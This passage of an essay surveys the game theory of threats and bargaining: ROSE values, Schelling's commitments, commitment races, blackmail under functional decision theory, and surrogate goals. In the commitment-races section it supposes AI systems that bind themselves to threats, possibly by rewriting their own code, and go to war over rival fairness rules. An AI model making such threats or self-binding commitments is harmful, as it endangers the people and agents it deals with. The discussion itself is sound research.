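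Perhaps we could cap each side's threats and see what their shares approach as the caps rise. If Ann's cap is A and Ben's is B, each threatens the maximum, and V = A − B.

| Ann's cap | Ben's cap | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000,006 | 1,000,000 | 8 | 2 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,005 | −499,995 |

If the caps rise together and stay equal, the shares stay at 5 each. If Ann's cap is always 6 higher, she always gets 8, and if it is always twice as high, her share grows without limit. The shares therefore depend on how we raise the caps, and the uncapped game gives us no reason to prefer one way over another. The infinite sums of rewards for paying and refusing had the same defect, since their result depended on the order of the terms.

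Theories of bargaining normally avoid this problem by assuming compactness. Nash requires the set of possible payoffs to be compact, which means, among other things, that a sufficiently large square can enclose it. He notes that any quantity that varies continuously over such a set reaches a maximum. If Ann has no cap, no square can enclose Ben's possible losses. Kalai and Kalai allow each player only finitely many actions, which also rules out unlimited threats. Tesfatsion (1975), in *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions*, drops the common requirement that the sets of strategies and payoffs be connected, but keeps compactness among her conditions for a unique solution in threat games.

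This assumption is harmless for hot-dog sellers, who can lose only a limited amount of business. A lower limit on Ben's utility would justify it in general, but the limit would then determine how much Ann gets. If Ben's utility could fall no lower than −1,000,000 and Ann could push it there without any loss to herself, her threat would be worth 500,000 to her.

### Would anyone choose that disagreement point?

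Even limited threats can cause trouble in bargaining. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, objects that the coco value rewards people for finding worse ways to hurt each other. If someone gains a power that she doesn't care about using, and her rival would pay $1,000 to avoid its use, she can demand $500 for leaving it unused.

Diffractor blames the condition that having more available actions never hurts a player. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If we give her a steering wheel, her opponent can demand that she sometimes swerve instead. Similarly, Ben might pay Ann generously to avoid harm if she had no more choice about causing it than a storm does, but it doesn't follow that he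 should pay as much when she can choose not to harm him.

The disagreement point also seems questionable. If the talks failed, Ann would gain nothing by spending 1 to harm Ben. She plans to do it only because she knows that he will split the surplus with her afterwards. Diffractor therefore suggests using a fallback that each side would want to follow, given what the other does. This could be a Nash equilibrium or, better, a correlated equilibrium, in which both players follow a shared random signal and neither gains by departing from its instructions. In our example, Ann's best fallback is to leave Ben alone, so the disagreement point is zero for both and each gets 5, whatever the value of D.

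This works only because harming Ben also makes Ann worse off. If harming him doesn't affect her own payoff, she is indifferent between harming him and leaving him alone, so both are equilibria and the rule doesn't determine which one to use. Diffractor acknowledges that there are usually many possible fallbacks and no principled way to choose among them.

Under this rule, a small change in what Ann wants can also greatly change her share. Suppose D is 100 and Ann gains 1 from harming Ben, instead of losing 1. Harming him is now her best fallback, so the disagreement point becomes 1 for her and −100 for him, and her share rises from 5 to 55.5. One commenter on the post pointed out that such a rule gives people a reason to change their preferences before they bargain, but didn't think this a very strong objection, since people may have reasons to misreport their preferences anyway.

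The same commenter also defended the threat-sensitive disagreement point. Updateless and functional decision theory tell an agent to choose a whole policy instead of judging each act when the time comes. The commenter argued that an agent who follows either theory should adopt a policy of driving straight ahead if the talks fail, because that policy gets her the most utility. On this view, Ann's threat isn't absurd, since a policy of harming Ben if he won't agree raises her share, and she loses nothing when he gives in.

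This is a good reply to the objection that no rational agent would choose such a fallback. But it assumes that Ben responds to the threat, and he can choose a policy too. If his policy is never to concede anything to have a threat removed, Ann's policy leaves her 1 worse off.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed another rule, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. A coin toss decides which player has the initiative, so no one has to choose a fallback.

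Suppose Ann wins the toss. She commits to a strategy and expects Ben to reply with whatever is best for himself. She then offers to pay him to choose the reply with the largest total instead. He accepts as long as he ends up slightly better off, so she keeps almost all of the difference. The most she can extract in this way is

S_A = the maximum, over Ann's strategies, of (largest total that Ben's reply can produce − most that Ben's reply can get for himself)

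Ben then makes an offer of his own. He proposes the joint plan with the largest total, T, guarantees Ann her S_A and keeps the rest. If Ben wins the toss instead, he gets S_B, which we calculate in the same way with the roles reversed, and Ann gets T − S_B. Averaging the two cases gives

Ann's ROSE value = T/2 + (S_A − S_B)/2

This has the same form as the coco value, but it compares how much surplus each player can extract rather than how far each can get ahead of the other.

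In our example, Ann and Ben can divide their 10 only if both accept the same division. If Ann has the initiative, she can demand all 10. Ben gets nothing whether he accepts or rejects this, so S_A is 10. By the same reasoning, S_B is 10, and each gets 5.

Now give Ann a button that lowers her payoff by 1 and Ben's by D, whatever he does. Pressing it lowers the most he can get for himself by D, so she can leave him with D less. But it also lowers the total by D + 1, so she would extract 9 instead of the 10 she can extract without pressing it. Their shares therefore stay at 5 each, whether D is 4 or a million. If pressing the button didn't lower her payoff, she would extract 10 whether or not she pressed it.

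If pressing the button gives her enjoyment worth 1, her ROSE value is 6. Ben compensates her for exactly what she gives up by not pressing it, and her share doesn't jump as it did under the fallback rule.

Diffractor proves a general version of this result for free buttons and any number of players. Each player gets buttons that can destroy the other players' utility, and may press them alongside any other action. Adding the buttons leaves every player's ROSE value unchanged, however strong or unequal they are.

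The buttons still need finite caps because the proof relies on compactness. This is less serious than it was for Nash's solution because the shares are the same at every cap, so it doesn't matter how we raise the caps. But the definition subtracts one expected value from another, and a player with no cap could use a lottery whose average harm is infinite. Both expected values would then be minus infinity, and their difference would be undefined.

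The ROSE value can also seem to give a player too little. Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which one player can either do nothing or sacrifice $1 so that the other gains $3. Under the coco value, he makes the sacrifice and receives $2, so each player is $1 better off. Under the ROSE value, he receives only $1, plus perhaps a cent to persuade him, and the other player keeps almost all of the $2 surplus. He would have done nothing on his own, so she owes him only enough to make helping worthwhile.

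In games like this one, where one player acts and the other can only pay, Diffractor shows that the ROSE value is the only one that meets five conditions. The conditions are that nobody gets less than she could guarantee on her own, the players reach the largest total, duplicate actions make no difference, extra actions never hurt the player who acts, and free power to destroy changes nothing. Anyone who accepts the first four but wants the man who sacrifices a dollar to get half the surplus must sometimes let threats affect the division.

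### Threats that depend on the answer

Ann's button harms Ben whatever he does, whereas someone making an ordinary threat inflicts the harm only if the target refuses. Diffractor admits that the ROSE value does not make ordinary threats worthless, and so calls it threat-resistant rather than threat-immune.

Suppose Ben has 10 and can give Ann any part of the money, but she has nothing to offer him. Without a threat, the ROSE value gives 10 to Ben and nothing to Ann. This doesn't change if Ann can press a button that harms Ben whatever he does, at no loss to herself. The coco value, by contrast, would give her 50 if the button could harm him by 100.

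Now suppose Ann can commit herself to harming Ben by D unless he hands over a certain amount. With the initiative, she demands D, or all 10 if D is larger than that. Ben does best by complying, so S_A is D up to a maximum of 10. If Ben has the initiative, he simply keeps his money, so S_B is 10. Therefore

Ann's ROSE value = 10/2 + (S_A − 10)/2 = S_A/2

A threat of 4 gets her 2, and a threat of 10 gets her 5. Threats of 100 or a million also get her 5, since Ben has only 10 to hand over. Diffractor makes the general point that such threats are rewarded in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them, rather than how bad they are.

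Ann therefore gains nothing by escalating once her threat is as large as everything Ben can give her. If there were no limit on what he could give, for example because he could go into debt without limit, a threat of D would be worth D/2 to her for every D, so a larger threat would again always be better. Diffractor later reported finding another rule that provably deals with such threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

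## Does committing first stop the escalation?

Ann would gain nothing by losing 1 to harm Ben once their talks had failed, and Ben knows it. To make her threat believable, she needs a commitment, a step that stops her from backing down later or penalises her if she does. A commitment might also end the escalation. If Ann has visibly committed to one demand, Ben can't move her by making a bigger threat, because she can no longer respond to it. But Ben can commit to a demand of his own too.

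### The advantage of having no choice

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates the tactic with the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

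The bet has to be hard to undo. Otherwise, the seller could find the third party, threaten to sell for $16,000, and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling suggests betting with several people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. Union leaders can get a similar effect by stirring up their members so much that the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted a low wage.

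Schelling also imagines a culture in which nobody can break a promise made with the words "cross my heart". Whoever makes a firm offer first wins, since the other side can only accept it or walk away. But if the two sides bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and the sale fails even though both wanted it. Someone who can't receive letters has an advantage, because news of a rival's commitment can't stop him from making his own.

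After such a collision, both sides would like to escape their commitments. Schelling points out that they may still fail, because each way of escaping leads to a different deal and they disagree about which deal they want. Ann could prepare by leaving herself a loophole, but if Ben can see it, he has less reason to believe her commitment.

### Threatening a small chance of disaster

A commitment to an enormous threat is hard to believe, and it is very costly if something goes wrong. Schelling's alternative is to commit to a chance of carrying the threat out. Suppose that if Ben complies, Ann gets 1 and he gets 0. If he defies her and she does nothing, she gets 0 and he gets 1. If she carries out the threat, he loses X and she loses Y. She arranges that, if he defies her, the threat will take effect with probability π. Defiance is then worth (1 − π) − π × X to him, so he complies if

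π > 1 / (1 + X)

If X is 99, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. Threatening certain punishment wouldn't make Ben any more compliant, but it would cost Ann far more if he defied her by mistake. Let P be the probability that he defies her whatever she threatens, perhaps because he misunderstood her or had already committed himself. Her expected payoff is

(1 − P) − P × π × Y

If P is 5 per cent and Y is also 99, threatening certain punishment is worth about −4 to her, while threatening a chance of punishment just above 1 per cent is worth about 0.9.

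This also changes what Ann gains by escalating. Suppose the disaster would give each of them a loss of D. The chance she needs is just above 1 / (1 + D), so her expected loss if Ben defies her is about D / (1 + D), which stays below 1 however large D is. If the disaster is a million times worse, she needs only about a millionth of the chance, and the threat works no better. However, she must be able to set such small chances accurately. If D is a million and she mistakenly sets the chance at one in a thousand instead of one in a million, her expected loss if Ben defies her is about 1,000.

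Chance is even more useful when the aim is to make someone act. Schelling imagines two people in a boat, one of whom threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. The other won't believe this threat, but may start rowing if the first rocks the boat so that it might tip over. The threatener shares the risk from the moment he begins, so it must be small enough for him to bear while he waits for an answer. The risk also accumulates as he waits, and a 1 per cent risk of disaster each week comes to about 41 per cent over a year.

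Schelling thought that limited war between nuclear powers worked partly in this way. Each new weapon or extra division makes all-out war a little more likely, even if neither government would choose it. If a government threatens a one-in-20 chance of all-out war and its enemy goes ahead anyway, there is still a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding that war. But the enemy can raise the risk too, and each side may keep raising it in the hope that the other will back down first. Unlike the strangers in the alley, two people rocking the same boat can't outbid each other forever, because the chance of tipping over can't exceed one, but they may well tip the boat over.

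### The price of backing down

Economists later turned Schelling's account into formal models. In Crawford's (1982) model, two people announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each decides whether to stick to their own or accept the other's offer. Backing down carries a penalty, and each person learns the size of their own penalty only after making a demand. If both find the penalty too large, they reach an impasse. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports that, surprisingly, every equilibrium of this model involves some possibility of impasse when large penalties are unlikely, perhaps because each side then expects the other to give way and so both ask for too much.

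The impasse disappears in models where everyone knows the costs in advance. Muthoo (1996) assumed that backing down costs more the further a bargainer has to retreat, and found that her share rises with the cost of each extra step. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gets a similar result from a simpler game. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100. Backing down costs Ann k_A dollars' worth of embarrassment for every dollar she concedes, and costs Ben k_B. If both stick to incompatible demands, they get nothing. In equilibrium their demands add up to exactly $100, and Ann's fraction of the money lies between

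k_A / (1 + k_A + k_B) and (1 + k_A) / (1 + k_A + k_B)

If k_A and k_B are both 1, she gets between a third and two-thirds.

She can't get more because a very large demand would make Ben prefer an impasse to backing down. Suppose he expects her to demand $80, and demands $50 himself. The two demands exceed the total by $30. If he backed down, he would get $20 and suffer $30 of embarrassment, so he prefers an impasse. If Ann backed down, she would get $50 and suffer $30 of embarrassment, so she gives way, and she would have done better to demand less.

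Greater embarrassment narrows the range. If k_A and k_B are both 100, Ann gets between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent. If k_A is 400 and k_B is 100, she gets about 80 per cent. As k_A and k_B both grow, her share approaches k_A / (k_A + k_B), which depends only on their ratio.

Dutta takes the penalties for backing down as given. If Ann and Ben could choose their own penalties, each would want a higher one than the other's, and neither would ever incur it, because their demands are compatible in equilibrium. With no limit on these penalties, they would still escalate by raising them, and neither would have a best penalty, just as neither had a best threat when both could do unlimited harm.

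Letting them try again after a failed round doesn't change this. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023), bargainers who both stick to their demands make new ones in the next period, and they lose by waiting because they are impatient. Equilibria in which neither side chooses its demands at random always end in agreement, with an upper limit on the delay. In some, the demands start extreme and gradually soften. If the players also abandon any plan that both would like to renegotiate, they agree at once. As the losses from backing down grow, only one division remains possible, and it depends on the ratio of those losses and on how patient each side is.

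### When commitments can fail

Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model is much less reassuring about impasse than these results. Each bargainer can give up a little utility to attempt a binding commitment. If attempts always succeed, eliminating strategies that are clearly worse than others leaves three possible outcomes: Ann takes everything, Ben takes everything, or conflict is highly likely. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, only one outcome remains, and it leads to conflict with probability q². For example, if attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, conflict occurs 81 per cent of the time.

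Ann and Ben each have a reason to try to commit to taking everything. If Ben has committed, Ann gets nothing by giving in, so she loses nothing more by colliding with him. If his attempt fails and hers succeeds, she can take everything. Trying is therefore worth the small loss it involves. This reasoning assumes that a collision would lose her only the deal. If it also destroyed something she already had, she would have a reason to hold back.

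Commitments do less damage when they don't last. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random. Both sides begin with incompatible commitments and wait until one side becomes free to agree. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the terms. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies attempts to commit that leave substantial doubt about whether a player will be committed. As both players' power to commit shrinks to zero, every equilibrium approaches a generalised version of Nash's bargaining solution.

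### A reputation for stubbornness

Ann may not need to commit herself if Ben thinks she might already have done so. In Abreu and Gul's (2000) model, some bargainers are irrationally stubborn and never give way, while others hold out in the hope of being mistaken for them.

Wolitzky (2011), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asks how much Ann can be sure of getting in this way. She announces a series of demands, and Ben thinks there is a probability of at least ε that she has no choice but to stick to it. She knows that he is rational, but nothing about what he expects her to do otherwise. She can then guarantee herself a fraction

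1 / (1 − ln ε)

of whatever they are dividing, where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to 30 per cent if ε is one in 10, 13 per cent if it is one in 1,000, and 7 per cent if it is one in a million. Even at Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion, the formula gives 2.6 per cent.

She secures this much by demanding exactly that share and raising the demand over time to make up for the delay. When the demand is small, Ben has little reason to reject it unless he expects Ann to reward him soon for holding out. If no reward comes, he quickly becomes convinced that she can't give way, and accepts. No other announcement guarantees her as much, so she has no reason to start with a more extreme demand. But Ann and Ben are dividing a fixed amount, and she can harm him only by making him wait.

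A target can protect a reputation too. Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, uses this to explain why brinkmanship often fails, as when US government shutdowns end in deals that change little. In Hwang's model, a proposer makes an offer in every period, and a vetoer either accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing for that period. The proposer doesn't know how poor an offer the vetoer would accept. He starts with an offer that only a weak vetoer would take if he likes risk, but not if he dislikes it.

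A weak vetoer knows that accepting an offer would reveal her weakness, and that every later offer would then leave her no better off than a veto, so she wants compensation in advance. Suppose that being thought strong would bring her an extra 10 in every later period, but only if the proposer is a type able to offer that much, which has a probability of one in 10. If she values each period 90 per cent as much as the one before, all later periods together count nine times as much as the current one, and her future reputation is worth 10 × 0.1 × 9 = 9 to her now. The proposer has to offer her at least that much, which is almost as much as he would offer a strong vetoer, so his brinkmanship gains him little.

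Hwang also finds that the vetoer may do better by setting a precondition for talks, as a union might refuse to negotiate until the employer rules out wage cuts. If weak and strong vetoers set the same condition, the proposer can't tell them apart. This works only if the proposer is likely to be able to meet the condition. The disaster in this model is also modest, since a veto blocks only one period's deal and nobody can enlarge the threat.

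### The commitment race

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, a blog post about advanced AI, worries that this haste may lead to disaster. The post concerns agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether somebody's past bad behaviour created the situation they face. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to anyone whose threat is credible.

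Here, Ann commits first if she makes her commitment without learning about Ben's and he learns about hers before making his own, even if she doesn't commit earlier in time. She therefore has a reason to commit before she has thought about Ben, when she knows least about what might go wrong.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand for more than Nash's solution as bullying. The other judges demands by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, they go to war because each sees the other's demand as bullying.

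The two rules can produce quite different splits. Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 units to share, but Ben can use only 5. Nash's rule gives them 5 each. The other rule gives each of them two-thirds of their maximum, so Ann gets 6.67 and Ben gets 3.33. If Ann will fight for her 6.67 and Ben for his 5, their demands exceed the total by 1.67, even though each demand is fair under a respectable theory.

Kokotajlo argues that agents may commit before they are sensible enough to foresee the problem. They would all be better off if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people can't bind themselves at will. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but fortunately for everyone, she couldn't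 make this a binding commitment. An AI system might be able to bind itself by altering its own code.

A commenter on the post made a better objection, that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns about it. In Chicken, a driver can put on a blindfold so that her opponent gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel, provided he knows about the blindfold in time. She could add a scanner that beeps if he swerves, so that she can still react to him. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. Another participant answered that they might crash anyway if each wrongly expected the other not to drive blind.

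Committing first also works only against people who give in. If Ann expects most of her rivals to have a policy of refusing threats, she should expect an aggressive commitment to lead mostly to fights, which is a strong reason for restraint. But if Ben expects people who refuse threats to change their minds when they meet someone who can't back down, he has a reason to make himself unable to back down. Each is relying on a guess about the other, and the race to commit first gives them both a reason not to check it.

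Perhaps Ann could avoid learning anything about Ben until she had worked out a fair way to deal with strangers. She wouldn't be exposed to his commitments while she thought, which would remove much of the pressure to rush. But Ben might still arrive at a different idea of fairness.

### Would a worse collision make people more careful?

A simple example, which none of these authors uses, helps show how the size of the disaster affects the race. Ann and Ben each decide whether to commit or wait, without seeing the other's choice. If both wait, they get 5 each. If only one commits, the other then sees this and gives in, so the committer gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both commit, the disaster happens and each loses D.

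As in the dollar auction, there are equilibria in which one player gives way, and another in which both choose at random. If both commit with the same probability, p, waiting is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p and committing is worth 8(1 − p) − D × p. In equilibrium these are equal, so

p = 3 / (D + 5)

When D is 10, Ann and Ben each commit 20 per cent of the time and collide 4 per cent of the time. When D is 100, they collide only about 0.08 per cent of the time. The expected harm from collisions, D × p², peaks when D is 5 and then shrinks towards zero, so above 5 a worse disaster makes them safer on average.

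Like random quitting in the dollar auction, this balance breaks down if either player slightly misjudges the other. When D is a million, each should commit about three times in a million. If Ann thinks Ben commits only once in a million, committing is worth about 7 to her and waiting about 5, so she commits. If Ben makes the same mistake about her, he commits too, and they collide and lose a million each.

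The result also changes if some people are committed whatever the stakes. Suppose there is a fixed probability e that Ben can't back down, perhaps because he bound himself years ago under a rule that made sense at the time. Anyone who commits against him then has an expected loss from collisions of at least e × D. In the last column of the table, Ann and Ben each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being committed in this way.

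| Cost of a collision (D) | Chance that each commits | Chance of a collision | Expected harm to each | Expected harm to each if e is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 0.08% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.0009% | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰% | 0.000009 | 100 |

When D is 10 or 100, the fixed chance makes no difference to the total, because players who are free to choose compensate by committing slightly less often. Once D is above 295, they stop committing, and the only collisions left are between two players who had no choice. These happen once in 10,000 encounters however large D is, so each player's expected harm, e² × D, rises in proportion to D.

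A free player who understands this will wait, and can expect 4.97, almost as much as if nobody ever committed. But a player who is already committed expects to lose 10,000 when D is a million, and can do nothing about it. Reducing e to one in a million would make collisions a hundred million times rarer, but the expected harm would still grow without limit as D increases.

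## Can a policy of refusal make threats unprofitable?

Ann and Ben each tried to win by committing to a demand, and they collided when both managed to commit. Ben could instead commit to refusing every threat. If everyone knows that he never pays, nobody can profit by threatening him. Pascal's plan for tomorrow's muggers only corrected his own errors, but this policy would also change what the threateners do. However, somebody may threaten Ben anyway, and refusing may then be far worse than paying.

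### The letter that shouldn't have come

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a blackmailer who has information that, if published, would do $1,000,000 of damage to her victim and as much to herself. She writes a program that will publish it unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly, and runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. He receives a letter telling him that it is running.

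If the blackmailer's target chooses an act now, he compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. Both standard decision theories recommend this. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best outcome, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. The blackmailer wrote to him because she knew he would reason this way, and she would have left him alone if his policy had been to refuse.

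Under functional decision theory, he asks which output of his decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The blackmailer has already worked through that procedure to predict him, so if it ends in refusal, she predicts refusal and sends no letter. Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) also recommends refusing, because the agent chooses a policy before taking account of what he has observed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if a blackmailer were about to steal its source code, an agent who follows causal decision theory would pay to bind itself to refuse. If it had not bound itself before the blackmail arrived, it would pay the blackmailer.

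Refusing costs nothing against a perfect predictor, but suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 per cent of the time. A policy of refusal then loses $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. Functional decision theory therefore tells the victim to refuse, even when he is holding the letter and knows that she has made a mistake. If she were wrong 0.11 per cent of the time, refusing would lose $1,100 on average and he should pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second figure as 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip.)

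So he should refuse only while

chance of a mistaken threat × harm < demand

With $1 billion at stake instead of $1 million, the blackmailer would have to be wrong less than once in a million times. Unlike the mugger in the alley, this blackmailer would at least have a reason to take more care as the harm grew, since she would suffer it too.

The case against refusing is that it comes too late to prevent anything. The program is already running, and the policy helps only when no letter comes, but the victim knows he has received one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect critics to call their agent deluded for acting as if she could control a mathematical function and events in her own past. They answer that, in a deterministic world, causal decision theorists also choose by imagining acts they could not really have taken.

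That is a fair answer to the charge of delusion, but someone could still hold that it is wise to become a person who refuses and unwise to refuse once the letter has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a procedure with an exception for letters already received would attract more letters. This is an excellent reason not to plan exceptions, but it is less persuasive to someone who never had a plan and now stands to lose $1,000,000. Anyone who can commit to refusing before a letter arrives can avoid the dispute, because both sides agree that he should make that commitment.

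### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky has also proposed a less drastic policy of giving in often, but not quite often enough for the threat to benefit the person making it. Suppose Ann proposes a division of $10, and both get nothing if Ben rejects it. He thinks $5 each is fair, but she offers him $4 and keeps $6. He accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so she expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer him half. If she offers him only $1, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. His aim is to make sure she gains nothing by being unfair, not to punish her.

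The same reasoning works for threats. Let g be what Ann gains if Ben gives in, k what she loses by carrying out her threat, and f what she would get from a fair deal. If he gives in with probability p, the threat is worth p × g − (1 − p) × k to her. This is less than f when

p < (f + k) / (g + k)

In Chicken, suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, she loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, they get nothing. They could instead toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average gain of 2 each, so f is 2, g is 5 and k is 100. The limit is 102/105, or about 97 per cent. If Ben swerves 97 per cent of the time, Ann gains 1.85 on average by driving straight at him, so she does better to accept the coin toss, which gives her 2. If she drives straight anyway, his expected loss is about 4, compared with 100 if he never swerves.

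The formula depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt Ann, and the harm to Ben doesn't appear in it. If the harm to him from a crash were a million instead of 100, and Ann's payoffs stayed the same, he should still swerve 97 per cent of the time. Provided he sticks to this, she gains nothing by threatening him with something worse for him.

Ben therefore has to know Ann's payoffs. Suppose a crash would really cost her only 10. The limit on how often he can swerve is then 80 per cent, and if he swerves 97 per cent of the time, driving straight is worth about 4.6 to her. She has a reason to exaggerate her losses, so that he gives in more often than he should. If he has no idea what she stands to gain or lose, the cautious policy is to refuse outright.

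He should also refuse outright if she would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, as with Pascal's mugger. The mugger has no fair claim to the wallet, so f is zero. If k is zero too, the limit is zero, and any chance that Pascal pays makes the threat worth trying.

### Threateners who don't respond

Randomised concession deters people who consider whether their threats will benefit them. An unresponsive threatener makes threats whether or not they will. She may enjoy the harm, or she may have committed herself too early. A participant in the discussion under *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 document from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, makes the second point. It would be irrational to threaten someone known to refuse, but the threatener may have bound herself when she expected her target to have a different policy. Commitment races carry the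 same danger.

If Ben made an exception for people who plainly can't back down, he would give everyone else a reason to make themselves unable to back down too. So he should treat a rock with a threat painted on it as he would treat Ann, and accept that the rock will sometimes hit him.

How much this costs him depends on the size of the harm. None of the authors discussed here makes the following calculation. Suppose that 1 per cent of potential threateners are unresponsive, that giving in costs Ben 1, and that refusing 3 per cent of the time is enough to deter everyone else. If he always paid, everyone would threaten him and he would lose 1 per encounter. If he refuses 3 per cent of the time and the harm is H, his expected loss is

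0.01 × (0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × H)

This is less than 1 only while H is below about 3,300.

| Harm (H) | Expected loss if he always pays | If he refuses 3% of the time | If he always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 3,300 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 300 | 10,000 |

If only one potential threatener in a million is unresponsive, the limit rises to about 33 million, but there is still a limit. The limit also rises with the demand. At a harm of 3.3 million, Ben would do equally well by following his policy or by handing over nearly 1,000 every time, so if the threatened harm has no cap, paying any amount can again be worthwhile.

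He might decide to refuse when the threatened harm is below the limit and pay when it is above. Every responsive threatener would then name a harm above the limit, and he would be paying everyone again.

The result is better for Ben if Ann would share the harm. Suppose k equals H, as in a war that ruins both sides. With the other figures from Chicken, the formula then requires him to refuse with a probability just over 3 / (5 + H). His expected harm from a threatener who can't back down is about 3 × H / (5 + H), which stays below 3 however large H is. If H is a million, refusing about three times in a million is enough. Schelling's small chances of disaster work the same way and are just as sensitive to mistakes about the odds.

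If Ann wouldn't share the harm, the outcome depends on how many unresponsive threateners could do harm on that scale. Far fewer than 1 per cent of people may be willing and able to inflict a harm of a million. If their share falls at least as fast as the harm rises, larger threats don't increase the policy's expected harm. Pascal's credence had to meet the same condition in the alley. Ben knows more than Pascal about ordinary blackmailers, but no more about people who could create 3^^^^3 victims.

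### Fair demands

The formula includes what Ann would get from a fair deal, so Ben needs a view of what is fair to use it. Ann may honestly disagree with his view. If she thinks she deserves $6 of the $10 because she did more of the work, and Ben thinks they deserve $5 each, he rejects her proposal at least one time in six, and both get nothing when he does. If she thinks she deserves $8, he rejects it at least three times in eight. He could revise his standard after many such failures, but then she could profit by pretending to have a more selfish standard than she does.

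One test for a threat is whether Ann would still do the harmful thing if she were certain that it could not influence anyone. A seller who rejects Ben's low price because another buyer has offered more isn't threatening him, since she would do so anyway. Ann is threatening him if she would spend 1 to hurt him only because he might then pay her.

This test identifies threats, but it doesn't show which ones Ben should resist. A government that jails people for not paying their taxes does so largely to influence everyone else, yet most people think it may fairly collect taxes. If Ben thinks his taxes are unfair, refusing to pay them 3 per cent of the time won't help him, because the government has many other taxpayers to consider and gains by making an example of him.

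### A water gun instead of a window

Another approach leaves Ben's concessions unchanged but reduces the harm when bargaining fails. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the next year.

Suppose Ben sends an AI system to negotiate with Ann, who could break his $50 window. He designs it to dislike being squirted with a water gun slightly more than it dislikes a broken window. Ann can now get as much, and perhaps a little more, by threatening to squirt the negotiator as by threatening to break the window. If it refuses and she carries out the threat to squirt it, Ben's window stays intact.

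Ann has to believe that the negotiator really minds being threatened with the water gun. If it gives in less readily to the water gun than to the threat against the window, she will go back to threatening the window. The surrogate threat should also be slightly easier for her to carry out, so that she prefers it. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a policy of giving in equally often to both kinds of threat is enough, and that the negotiator needn't acquire a new desire.

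Surrogate goals could greatly reduce the losses in the table above. If a threatener switched to the water gun, Ben would lose at most the amount demanded, however large the original threat and even if she would never back down. But adopting the surrogate goal would not stop a threatener who had already committed to breaking the window. The surrogate threat must also be able to grow as large as the real one. If no amount of water matters more to the negotiator than $1,000, someone who can do $1,000,000 of damage will ignore the water gun.

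This removes the waste when a threat fails, but it does not make threats unprofitable, since Ann still gets what she would have got before.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is roughly an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how people bargain that leaves no one worse off and someone better off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players can agree to tell their representatives to use only some of the strategies and to value the outcomes differently. They need to know only that the agreement will leave no player worse off, not how the representatives will play.

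For example, two countries about to fight over some territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. Neither gives up any bargaining power, and nobody has to fight, but they have to agree on those chances.

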